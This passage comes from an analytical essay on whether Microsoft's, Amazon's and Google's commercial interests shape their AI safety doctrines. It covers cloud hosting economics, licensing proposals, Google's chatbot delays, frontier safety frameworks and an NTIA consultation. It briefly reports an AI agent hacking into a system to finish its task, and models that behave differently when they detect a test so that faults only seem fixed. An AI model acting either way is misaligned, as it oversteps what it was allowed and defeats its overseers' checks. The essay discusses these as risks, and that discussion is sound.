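| Open-weight model through the cloud's service | $40 | $0 | $25 | $25 |
| Open-weight model on rented machines | $35 | $0 | $25 | $20 |
| Open-weight model on its own hardware | No fee, but the insurer pays for hardware, power and staff | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The cloud seller makes the same profit on the closed model as on the open one it hosts, although the insurer's bill is 60% lower with the open model. It loses $5 of that profit if the insurer takes over running the model, and all $25 if the insurer leaves. It therefore cares more about where the model runs than about whether the weights are public. But the two are linked, because the insurer can take the model elsewhere only if the weights are public.

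A cloud seller loses more when customers leave a closed model if it owns a stake in the model's developer. Suppose it owns a quarter of the developer, which makes $30 profit on its $60 from each customer. Each customer of the closed model is then worth $32.50 a month to the cloud seller instead of $25. Now suppose a good open-weight model appears and, out of 100 customers, 50 keep the closed model, 40 switch to the open one on the same cloud and 10 move to their own hardware. The cloud seller would lose $625 a month and need 25 new open-model customers to make up the loss. Without the stake, it would lose $250 and need only 10. Licences such as Meta's for Muse Spark Open could also reduce what a cloud seller earns from an open model.

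The profit on storage and databases matters in practice. According to Wallstreetcn (2025), Nadella told Patel in November 2025 that a significant part of Microsoft's margin came from the services around AI work, and that a fairly powerful open model would always be available. In June 2026 he said Microsoft had turned down easy money from selling raw computing power to new AI labs, partly because leading labs would eventually build their own infrastructure, according to 卜's *微软CEO深度访谈*. He preferred to save the capacity for business customers and Microsoft's own products. Nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than frontier developers. A company that wants many such customers has a reason to offer them whatever model they like.

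Microsoft can also earn money when a model runs outside its cloud, because it sells Windows. On the July call, Nadella described an opportunity for Windows to supply "unmetered intelligence", meaning AI that runs on a person's own device without a charge for each request. Amazon has more to gain from moving customers off their own machines. Jassy estimated that about 85% of global IT spending still goes to equipment on customers' premises, and he expects most of it to move to the cloud over 10 to 20 years. On this evidence, we would expect Amazon to warn more loudly than Microsoft about models that customers run themselves.

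### The safety case for hosting

The safety case for hosting is that the host can monitor use, block abusers, and repair or withdraw a model. The host can use a second AI system, trained to recognise misuse, to check each request and answer. It can also look for patterns across requests, such as a user splitting the work of writing malware into questions that each look harmless. Being able to withdraw a model matters most if the host discovers a dangerous ability that testing missed.

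Each of these powers has limits. A banned user can open another account or steal one. Monitoring conflicts with privacy, which many businesses pay for, and the power to cut off criminals also lets a host cut off a customer it has a dispute with. But without the host's powers, a developer that discovers a serious problem can do little except publish a warning and a corrected version, and anyone who wants to misuse the model will keep the old one.

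Publishing the weights doesn't remove these powers from every copy, because a cloud that hosts an open-weight model keeps them over its own.

| Power | Closed model on the cloud's service | Open weights on the cloud's service | Open weights on rented machines | Open weights on the user's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Yes | Yes | Little: the cloud sees the account and the computing it uses, but not normally the requests | No |
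| Cut off an abuser | Yes | Yes, but the abuser can run the model elsewhere | Yes, but the abuser can run the model elsewhere | No |
| Repair the model | Yes | The cloud's copy only | Only if the customer installs the repair | Only if the user installs the repair |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | The cloud's copy only | No, though the cloud can close the account | No |

How much this loss matters depends on who is likely to cause the harm. A hospital that uses an open model to summarise notes has good reason to install repairs, and may be glad to let a cloud company do it. Someone planning a biological attack will choose a model that no one monitors. The case for hosting is therefore strongest for models that could help a few people do enormous harm, and much weaker for preventing the ordinary mistakes that most customers worry about.

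The safety case supports having a competent operator who can stop the model and whom the authorities can hold to account. That operator doesn't have to be a large cloud company, since a university or government laboratory can also keep records, restrict access and install fixes on its own servers. Microsoft and Amazon have an interest in persuading governments that the operator should be a company like themselves, so the details of their proposals matter.

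### What Microsoft asked for in 2023

Microsoft published *Governing AI* on May 25, 2023, about two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and its president, Brad Smith, presented it in Washington. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* reports that Microsoft proposed building on the US government's voluntary risk framework, requiring "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure, and licensing powerful models. According to OnMSFT, Smith wanted a new government agency to license the infrastructure as well as the models.

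A safety brake lets people stop an AI system, such as one that runs an electrical grid. The blueprint would require the system's operator to build in the brake and test it regularly. The system would also have to run in a licensed data centre, which could stop it if the operator's brake failed.

This is close to what Yandle's theory predicts for a cloud company. A government could require operators to prove that they can stop the system within a few seconds, wherever it runs. Microsoft instead asked for a rule requiring a particular kind of data centre, which it already owned. A utility with its own secure servers would have had to get a licence or move the system to a company that had one.

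The safety argument for the second layer is reasonable. An operator that has lost control of its systems, perhaps to hackers, may be unable to apply its own brake, and an outside company might still be able to cut the power. This supports having an independent second layer, but it doesn't explain why a utility and another firm couldn't provide one on the utility's premises.

Licences would also have suited Microsoft because their fixed costs would have been harder for smaller hosts to bear. The blueprint called for cloud companies to know who their customers were, as banks must. That duty would cost Microsoft money, but it would give large clouds a semi-official role in policing AI. A small host would find that role hard to fill, and people who only publish model weights could not fill it at all.

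Licensing would have affected open-weight models most, because an agency could hardly require a model to run only in approved data centres as a condition of its licence if anyone could download it. The proposal could therefore have protected the money Microsoft made from Azure's servers and OpenAI's models. But Microsoft could also have adopted a sincere argument for licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended licensing to a US Senate committee nine days earlier, and many researchers with nothing to sell were worried about GPT-4.

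### What Microsoft has said since

Microsoft kept promoting the blueprint for the rest of 2023. In June it published a European version, *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023), which repeated the call for safety brakes. In his Senate testimony that September, Smith (2023) argued that holding deployers of AI accountable would let society use it more widely. He added that countries that lead in adopting a technology often do better than those that invent it. This emphasis on adoption suits Microsoft because its income grows with the use of AI, whoever develops the models.

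By February 2024, Microsoft's emphasis had moved towards access. Its AI Access Principles, as summarised by Redmond Channel Partner (2024), included promises to protect its data centres, follow its own responsible AI standard and obey laws that might limit its fees for moving data out of its cloud. Under the blueprint, governments would have decided whether a data centre was secure enough, whereas the principles made security one of Microsoft's promises to its customers.

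Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) covers the company's own most capable models. Microsoft watches for early signs of dangerous abilities, tests a model more thoroughly if it finds them, and chooses safeguards in proportion to the risk. The framework leaves "longer-term or more speculative capabilities" to research. This is self-regulation, although a company could regulate itself this way and still want a licensing law.

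Nadella explained his views more fully on the All-In podcast in September 2026, after several leading labs had announced slowdowns. *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (林, 2026) reports that he regards an agent's hacking into a system to finish its task as a bug, like a database losing data. An engineer who finds such a bug, in his view, stops the system and fixes it. He recommended continuous monitoring of agents, with auditable records, and independent testing. His position is much calmer than that of Suleyman, his own AI chief, who argues for containment.

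The comparison with a database works well for faults that engineers can reproduce and correct, but less well for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Engineers may think they have fixed a fault in such a model when they have only trained it not to show the fault during tests. Nadella's remedy also works only if somebody can stop the system, and nobody can do that once thousands of people have downloaded it.

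Despite this, he said open and closed models should exist side by side, and that open models act as a welcome check on closed ones, as Linux did on Windows. Microsoft is one of the largest companies building applications on top of models, and he warned that such companies couldn't survive if model developers took all the profit.

Microsoft would still have something to sell under his remedies. Businesses use its Agent 365 product to register and control their AI agents. Two months after the launch, customers had registered nearly 40 million agents. A rule requiring auditable monitoring would increase demand for such products, but competitors could sell them too, and they work whether or not a model's weights are public. Independent testing gives Microsoft no comparable advantage.

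Nadella's warning about AI labs in July 2026 is a better test of Microsoft's motives, because two of the company's interests conflicted. He told businesses that the labs were absorbing their know-how. As Fortune (2026) observed, this was good for his business, and such rhetoric might also push companies towards open-weight models. But Microsoft owned more than a quarter of OpenAI and part of Anthropic, the two labs with the most to lose from such a shift. If these investments had mattered most, he would have had reason to keep quiet. His warning suggests that Microsoft's interest in selling a platform for every model outweighed its interest in the success of any one developer.

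Microsoft was less independent of any one model than it advised others to be. Nadella praised a system in which "every model is substitutable", but The Next Web reported that on the day the filing disclosed OpenAI's $24.1 billion, an executive told staff to use OpenAI's model by default.

### Amazon's doctrine of choice

Amazon's leaders talk about AI safety mainly in terms of giving customers good controls, with the cloud company supplying safeguards for whichever models customers choose. On the October 2026 call, Jassy predicted that within two to three years, six to eight models would be able to handle at least 95% of the work customers need, and that most customers would use several. According to Millward, Jassy argued that businesses want access to competing models without giving up security, controls or the ability to switch.

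With Bedrock Guardrails, for example, a customer decides which topics and kinds of content to block, and Amazon's software checks the model's inputs and outputs. The same rules can apply to models from different developers, so a customer can keep them when it switches models. This makes the safeguards part of Amazon's product and the models easier to replace, much as Spolsky would have predicted.

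The third element is shared responsibility, which AWS applied to cloud security long before it sold chatbots. AWS protects its buildings, hardware and underlying software, while customers protect their data and decide who can use it. Customers are responsible for more when they rent a bare machine than when they buy a finished service. For AI, AWS secures Bedrock, but customers decide whether a model suits the task and what an agent may do.

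Giving such decisions to the customer makes sense because a bank, for example, knows more than Amazon does about what its agents should be allowed to do with an account. The principle also limits what Amazon is responsible for. That may benefit Amazon less than it seems, since in Tsoy's model a provider that bears more liability can charge higher fees. A more serious weakness is that the principle divides responsibility between the two parties to a contract, so it does little for a stranger harmed by someone who downloaded a model without signing a contract.

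In February 2025 Amazon published a framework for catastrophic risks from its own frontier models, with thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. It promised not to release a model that crossed a threshold unless suitable safeguards were in place. Microsoft published the first version of its framework the same month. Both companies had promised such documents at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, as had many developers that don't run clouds, so the frameworks are weak evidence about the influence of cloud revenue.

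None of this requires a law that would send customers to Amazon. Some of Amazon's tools work without its servers. In the third quarter of 2026 it previewed Strands Box, open-source software that limits what an agent can do. Amazon promised that it enforces the rules "no matter where your agent runs". A company determined to present its own cloud as the only safe place for AI wouldn't release such software for free. But free tools can also attract developers who later buy computing power, so Amazon may lose nothing by releasing it.

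### Open models on both clouds

Microsoft advertises a catalogue of more than 11,000 models, many of them open, and Amazon's Bedrock offers Chinese models that compete with those of Anthropic, which Amazon partly owns. If cloud sellers preferred closed models, we would expect them to make open ones hard to find. The catalogues are therefore evidence against a preference for closed models, but not against a preference for models that run on the sellers' own servers. This fits the worked example, in which a cloud seller earns as much from an open model as from a closed one.

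Phi, a family of small language models, is stronger evidence because Microsoft gave several of the models away. It released them under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify them almost without restriction, and they can run on hardware that Microsoft doesn't own. CIO Dive reported that people had downloaded Phi models 60 million times by October 2025. But Phi models are far less capable than frontier models, so Microsoft gave up few sales and took little risk by releasing them. A cloud company could do the same and still believe that the most powerful models belong on monitored servers.

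Microsoft's July 2026 agreement with the French developer Mistral is more direct evidence about hosting. It lets customers run Mistral's models on Microsoft's cloud, on equipment the customer controls, or in "fully disconnected environments". Microsoft can't monitor requests or install repairs remotely in disconnected environments, so it has agreed to sell a service without some of the main safety advantages of hosting. Governments and other cautious customers want that independence, and Microsoft would rather give up those advantages than lose the sales.

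### Two similar companies, two doctrines

Few Big Tech companies have AI businesses as similar as Microsoft's and Amazon's. Each rents out computing power, resells rival models, develops its own and owns part of Anthropic. Yet their safety doctrines differed sharply in 2023. Microsoft's president presented a licensing plan in Washington and then to the Senate, while Amazon's views appeared mostly in descriptions of its services. The strong version of the business-model thesis can't explain this difference if we treat the two companies simply as cloud sellers. The difference is also the opposite of what the thesis would predict, because Amazon had more to gain from discouraging customers from running AI on their own hardware.

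Microsoft's and Amazon's commercial positions in 2023 partly resolve the problem. Azure was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI had the strongest model on the market. Amazon had announced Bedrock only in April and had no model of similar quality. Licences would have protected Microsoft's lead and hindered the developers whose models Amazon hoped to sell. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on OpenAI's lead as much as on cloud revenue, and we chose it after seeing what the companies did.

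Smith's earlier views may also explain why Microsoft asked for regulation. Smith, a lawyer, had publicly called for regulation of facial recognition in 2018, a year before Microsoft first invested in OpenAI. In his foreword to the blueprint, he recalled that he had devoted a chapter of a 2019 book to AI and ethics. He might well have proposed new rules after GPT-4 even if Microsoft had owned no part of OpenAI. But his record doesn't explain why those rules would have included licensed data centres, which commercial interest explains better.

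Since then the two businesses have become more alike, and so have their doctrines. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic and developed its own models, while OpenAI's GPT-6 models are available on Amazon's Bedrock. Nadella and Jassy now give customers nearly the same advice, which is to use several models, avoid dependence on any of them and buy the controls from a cloud company. The thesis predicts this convergence. A change of leaders doesn't explain it, because Nadella and Smith led Microsoft throughout. Politics might explain why Microsoft stopped asking for licences, since the US administration that took office in January 2025 revoked its predecessor's executive order on AI and had little interest in licences. But politics doesn't readily explain why Microsoft also started praising open models as a check on closed ones, whereas the company's wish to sell every customer a choice of models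 accounts for both changes.

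## Did Google's caution protect its search business?

Google had a capable chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but kept it from the public. Its executives said the technology wasn't safe or accurate enough. Many observers suspected that Google was protecting its search advertising and that the safety reasons were a pretext. These are separate claims, because fear of losing advertising revenue could have delayed the chatbot even if the executives' safety concerns were sincere.

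Google could have feared chatbots for two reasons. A good chatbot might lead people to search less and see fewer advertisements, and a bad one might damage Google's reputation for accuracy. A company worried about its reputation wants a safer chatbot, but one worried about lost searches would prefer that nobody had a chatbot.

### What an answer costs a search company

Google earns money from search mainly when somebody clicks on an advertisement. A person looking for running shoes may click on several shops' ads before buying a pair. If a chatbot recommends one pair and one shop, that person has less reason to click, and fewer advertisers get a chance to bid for their attention.

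An answer also costs more to produce than a page of links, because a language model computes it piece by piece, while a search engine mostly looks up results in an index it has already built. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard search, though he expected the cost to fall quickly. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 searches.

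| | Page of links | Early chatbot answers | Cheaper answers with advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | $50 | $30 | $45 |
| Cost of serving | $2 | $20 | $4 |
| Profit | $48 | $10 | $41 |

Without a competitor, the company would lose $38 per 1,000 searches by replacing links with early chatbot answers. If it had a competitor and switching would keep every user, it should still switch only if it would otherwise lose more than 79% of its searches. Once answers are cheaper and carry advertisements, that threshold falls to 15%. A start-up has no advertising revenue to lose, so it can launch a chatbot as soon as it expects to gain from one.

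Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less than a newcomer from an invention that replaces the monopolist's own product. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist may still hurry to get an invention first if a rival would otherwise use it to enter the market. If both arguments hold, a search company will hold back its chatbot while nobody else has a good one, and rush to release it when somebody does.

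### From Meena to Bard

The fullest account of Google's internal debate is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started a chatbot called Meena as a side project, and Google described it in a 2020 research paper. The team wanted to release it, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with its early model GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, said Google's leaders refused because Meena didn't meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman said only that reviewers had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years.

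Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT, later joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. Shazeer and De Freitas asked Google to give outside researchers access, to build LaMDA into Google Assistant and to offer a public demo. Executives turned them down several times. The two left in late 2021 to found Character, a chatbot company, although Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had personally asked them to stay.

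Fear of losing searches doesn't easily explain why Google refused even a limited release. A few hundred researchers testing LaMDA would have had no effect on advertising revenue, but one of them could have published an offensive or absurd conversation. Shazeer, who had every reason to be critical of Google, said on a podcast that the company had feared the consequences of a chatbot saying something wrong, according to Business Insider's *A former Google researcher behind a seminal AI paper* (2023). As a researcher, though, he may not have heard everything executives said about revenue.

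Google also presented LaMDA publicly in May 2021, when Pichai played recorded conversations in which it spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. According to 9to5Google (2023), Google hoped to bring better conversation to Search, Assistant and its office software. This counts against the idea that Google wanted to suppress the technology, although announcing LaMDA without launching it meant Google could claim a lead in AI while keeping its search revenue safe.

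Google was moving slowly towards releasing LaMDA before ChatGPT appeared. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired after he claimed that LaMDA was sentient, said the company considered releasing a version in May 2022 but decided against it when his claims caused controversy inside Google. From August 2022, Google let small groups of people try LaMDA on a few narrow tasks in an app called AI Test Kitchen.

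ChatGPT became popular within days, and at a staff meeting that December, Google employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, replied that Google had much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up if it gave people wrong information, so it had to move more conservatively, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* (2022). Dean also accepted that chatbots met a real need, 9to5Google reported. His answer is the best evidence that commercial interest influenced Google's caution, because he named the interest himself. It is also evidence that the safety concern was not a pretext, because he told staff the commercial reason openly and tied it to a real defect in the product.

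The same month, executives declared a "Code Red" to concentrate on AI. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, the day before Microsoft showed a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. One of Google's advertisements for Bard included a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on March 21.

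### Did the reasons change, or only the willingness to release?

Google's stated reasons for caution hardly changed between 2020 and early 2023. In December 2022, James Manyika, who oversaw technology and society at Google, spoke of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Robison, 2022, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*). A few weeks later, he, Pichai, Dean and other leaders signed a statement that also warned of AI's risks, according to The Decoder. While Google was preparing to launch Bard, Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of search, compared models like LaMDA to a child who makes up a plausible answer when they don't know the real one.

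Google accepted more risk when it released Bard. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reports that the company lowered some of its standards for the release, which made employees uneasy. Google said that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products and that, amid so much excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect, though excitement suggests that people will use a chatbot, not that its answers are accurate.

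A company that cared about safety could still have changed its decision in these months. Google said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, but gradual improvement doesn't explain why it rushed to launch within weeks of a competitor. A better defence is that one more unreliable chatbot adds less harm when millions of people already use another. The risk to Google's reputation may also have fallen, because people had learned from ChatGPT to expect mistakes. But Google didn't make these arguments for Bard at the time, and investors' reaction to the telescope error suggests that they weren't ready to forgive such mistakes.

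Google's research policy changed at the same time. Its researchers had published the design of the transformer in 2017 and a paper on the chatbot Meena in 2020. Google would hardly have allowed this if it had seen chatbots chiefly as a threat to search. After the Code Red, researchers working on language models found it harder to get approval to publish. Competition explains this change better than safety does, because Google was limiting what competitors could learn from its papers while giving the public access to a less reliable product.

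The timing fits the prediction from Arrow's and Gilbert and Newbery's work, which supports the claim that Google was cautious in order to protect its search business. The timing is weaker evidence that Google was dishonest, because its executives described the same faults before and after the launch, and the faults were real.

### Reasons to wait that had little to do with search

Tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that didn't exist. Other companies' chatbots had also failed in public. Microsoft withdrew one called Tay in 2016 after users prompted it to praise Hitler. Two weeks before ChatGPT's launch, Meta took down the public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing. Meta had no search business to protect, but it acted after three days of complaints that Galactica invented facts.

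Anthropic is a more useful comparison, because it too held back a chatbot. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than offer it to the public. In March 2023 it explained that it had begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic sold no advertising, yet like Google it released its chatbot only after ChatGPT came out. This weakens the case that search must explain Google's timing, although Anthropic was a much smaller company and had far fewer means of launching a popular product.

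Character's later troubles also make Google's caution look less like a pretext. In 2024, parents sued the company over harm to their children, including the death of a 14-year-old boy who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Google's reviewers may not have foreseen such harm, but they were right that a persuasive conversational program could be dangerous. Google was also a defendant, partly because it had licensed Character's technology and rehired Shazeer and De Freitas that August.

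Google's treatment of one critic doesn't fit its doctrine well. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, said that Google fired her in late 2020 after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA and complained about the request in an email. Google denied firing her and said that her research wasn't rigorous enough. If concern about these risks had guided Google's decisions, it would probably have welcomed her paper. Concern for its reputation explains the episode more easily, because a faulty chatbot and a paper about its faults could both embarrass the company.

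Google's concern with catastrophic risk has a separate history at DeepMind, the London laboratory it bought in 2014. DeepMind's founders worried about powerful AI before chatbots threatened any company's revenue. Its researchers published simple test environments for unsafe behaviour in 2017 and a long catalogue of the risks of language models in December 2021. This history makes it implausible that Google invented its safety doctrine to defend search. But it doesn't explain the decisions on LaMDA, because a different part of Google built that chatbot and the objections to it concerned fairness, accuracy and ordinary safety.

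### What the antitrust case revealed

The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, during the arguments about LaMDA. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken the law. His evidence included a 2020 study in which Google found that it could make search significantly worse without losing search revenue. A company with so little fear of losing users had little commercial reason to rush out an expensive and unreliable new product. The study therefore supports Arrow's explanation for the delay, although it does not cover LaMDA.

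In the second stage of the case, in 2025, Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time that April, which he attributed to AI. Google replied that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices. A Google executive also testified that the company had begun paying Samsung to install its Gemini chatbot on new phones. Google had long defended its search business by paying to be the default search engine on other companies' devices, and it was now using a similar method to protect its place in chatbots.

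We should treat some of this testimony with care. Google had an interest in telling the court that AI companies were strong competitors, since that made harsh remedies look unnecessary. Apple received billions of dollars a year from Google and wanted the payments to continue. Mehta nevertheless accepted that generative AI had changed the course of the case. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he prohibited exclusive contracts for distributing either search or the Gemini app.

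### Advertising inside the answer

In May 2024, Google put AI answers, called AI Overviews, at the top of search results in the United States. It was now taking the risk to its reputation that Dean had warned about eighteen months earlier, and doing so in its most valuable service. Some early answers were absurd, including advice to put glue on pizza. Google limited the kinds of questions that would trigger an AI answer and improved the system, but kept the product.

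Google's fear that people would click less had some basis. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The comparison isn't exact, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question than others. It also covers links to websites rather than advertisements, so it shows a bigger danger to publishers than to Google. Google's executives had worried about publishers in 2023 and said they wanted AI answers to link to sources to avoid upsetting them.

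Google can choose which searches get an AI answer and which get advertisements. An AI answer about a mountain's height uses computing power but loses Google little revenue, because few companies would pay to advertise beside it. Google began placing advertisements in AI Overviews for commercial searches in late 2024, and it told investors in 2025 that searches with these summaries earned about as much as searches without them.

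Google's advertising business has survived so far. Its advertising revenue rose from $59.0 billion in the last quarter of 2022 to $82.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when clicks on its advertisements were up by 8%, according to Rijo. These totals include YouTube and don't show how much Google would have earned without competition from chatbots. Still, the growth suggests that any executive who resisted chatbots in 2021 to save search overestimated the danger. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, so a chatbot can evidently become an advertising business itself.

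### From the AI Principles to the Frontier Safety Framework

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a military programme to identify objects in drone footage. It promised to avoid unfair bias and to build and test its AI for safety. It also listed technologies it would not develop, including weapons and surveillance that violated accepted international norms, according to DatacenterDynamics. That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would comply with the principles. It also lacked some of the security approvals it needed, so it may have given up less revenue than the contract's value suggests.

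In February 2025, Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance. Fortune (2025) reported that Manyika and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, cited a "global competition" for leadership in AI. The Office of Senator Markey published a letter that called Google's replacement language vague. This time competition changed both Google's doctrine and the reason Google gave for it. The change had no connection to Google's search business, which doesn't sell weapons, but it suited the company's cloud business, which wants governments as customers.

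On the same day, Google strengthened another area of its safety doctrine by publishing the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The first version, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biological threats, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The second addressed *deceptive alignment*, in which a model hides that its goals differ from its developers'. The timing of the two changes suggests that Google wasn't simply becoming less careful.

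Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines dangerous levels of capability and requires tests to detect when a model is approaching one. Before releasing a model that has reached such a level, Google must judge whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. The framework covers cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, AI research, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It does not cover ordinary false answers, the main danger to Google's reputation in search.

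Under the framework, Google may still consider competitors' conduct when it decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, including what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If similar models have few safeguards, then by the framework's reasoning Google's release probably adds little risk. The same argument could have justified releasing Bard in 2023. It is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer relies on it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. It also makes Google's motives harder to judge, because the framework would allow Google to follow a competitor on safety grounds in the same situations where it would want to follow for commercial reasons.

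The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the 2026 version an improvement but criticised its thin section on governance and its reliance on Google's own judgment. A few months later, Google decided to move about 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks from DeepMind to the unit that deals with public policy and governments (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*). The move could help them work with regulators, but it could also bring them closer to people whose job is to defend the company's interests.

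### Gemma and Gemini

Google keeps the weights of Gemini, its main family of models, private, but publishes those of a smaller family called Gemma. It released the first Gemma models in February 2024, and around the same time urged caution about open weights in a submission to the US government. Google's safety framework allows an exception to its security rules if the company decides that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. Under this doctrine, Google therefore decides model by model whether to release weights openly.

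Protecting search explains part of this policy. Publishing Gemini's weights would help other companies build answer services that compete with Google, whereas a small model that runs on a phone is a poor substitute for a search engine. But cloud and subscription revenue explains the policy equally well, since Google charges for access to Gemini. Meta, which has no search engine of comparable importance, also publishes smaller or older models and keeps its best ones private.

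Gemma complements Android rather than search. Google based Gemini Nano 4, its model for Android devices, on Gemma 4, and said that Nano 4 ran up to four times as fast as its predecessors and used up to 60% less battery (9to5Google, 2026). Developers who build software around Gemma make Android more attractive, and Google doesn't pay for computing done on the phone. Spolsky's theory of complements predicts that Google would publish models of this kind.

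### The restrictions of October 2026

On September 30, 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, but initially limited access to vetted cybersecurity experts. It wanted to prevent hackers from misusing the model, according to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Argon reached paying users about two weeks later. On October 28, Google introduced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and again restricted it to selected cyber defenders. *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Google planned to gather feedback and refine its safeguards before a wider release. Without safeguards, Carbon scored 88.2% on a test of finding flaws in real software and 54.8% on a test of whether attackers could exploit such flaws. The restriction lasted 13 days, until Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses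 and consumers on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

A desire to protect search is a poor explanation for this delay. Google had already given paying users Argon, which could answer ordinary questions very well, and search had included AI answers for more than two years. The stated danger was hacking, and the first users were people who could repair software before attackers got the same tool. Anthropic, which has no search business, had similarly restricted its Claude Mythos Preview. The US government had set up a voluntary process for vetting powerful models, and Google gave the government early access to Argon.

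The delay did cost Google nearly two weeks of wider sales while it had the highest-scoring model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that Carbon was first on the Artificial Analysis index when Google restricted it, although it led Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by only one point. The sacrifice was small, but it was larger than any Google made for safety when it hurried to announce Bard.

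Google's cloud business may have recovered some of that cost. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page, organisations apply for early access by contacting their Google Cloud account team, and Google checks their background and forbids them to share the models.

Customers who want the newest defensive tools before their competitors therefore have a reason to buy Google's cloud services. This commercial benefit is compatible with restricting access for safety, since any developer that restricts a dangerous model has to choose which users to trust, and existing customers are easier to check than strangers.

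### What guarding search still explains

Google's search business explains its pace in releasing a chatbot in 2021–2023 better than it explains its safety doctrine. Google had a profitable search monopoly, so it could wait for a better chatbot, and it stopped waiting when a competitor threatened search. It refused to give even a few outsiders access because it feared for its reputation, and the chatbot's faults gave it reason to. All of this could be true even if executives' safety concerns were sincere, and no executive is on record as saying privately that they were invented.

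The explanation has weakened as Google's business has changed. Since 2024, Google has sold advertisements inside AI answers, so a better model can raise search revenue as well as threaten it. Google's safety framework deals mostly with catastrophes that search users wouldn't pay to prevent, and its decisions on model weights and early access fit its cloud and phone businesses at least as well as they fit search.

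Shopping agents could revive the conflict between Google's AI products and its search business. An agent that compares products and buys one for its owner doesn't need to look at advertisements, so Google could lose some of its most valuable searches to a very good one. If Google held back such agents on safety grounds while companies without advertising released similar ones and had few accidents, the suspicion that its caution protects search would deserve more weight than it does in the case of Carbon. If Google released them early and let them ignore advertisers, it would be hard to argue that protecting search still determines what the company considers safe.

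## When companies answered the same question, did their answers match their interests?

Companies usually choose when to talk about AI safety and which part of it to discuss, so two companies may seem to disagree when they are only talking about different things. A public consultation removes much of this problem because a government asks everyone the same questions and sets one deadline. The best example is from early 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, consulted the public on open-weight models. Meta, Google and Microsoft all responded at length.

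### What the NTIA asked

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a report on powerful models whose weights are widely available. To prepare it, NTIA asked the public nine main questions in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The questions covered how to define openness, how the risks of public weights compare with those of private ones, the benefits of public weights, and rules that might manage the risks. In one sub-question, NTIA asked what role the government should take in "supporting or restricting the availability" of weights. Written comments were due by March 27, 2024, and NTIA received 332 (NTIA 2024).

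Because the companies had the same deadline, none was reacting to a new model or law that the others hadn't seen. They also responded to the same wording, so they all had to say whether open weights were riskier than private ones, rather than whether AI was risky in general. All of them were writing for the same officials and on the public record.

But commenters could skip questions or not comment at all, so a missing answer is hard to interpret. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* describes comments from 12 companies, but none from Amazon or Anthropic. Amazon's absence matters more, because an answer from a second large cloud seller would have helped separate the influence of cloud revenue from other factors particular to Microsoft.

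### Four answers

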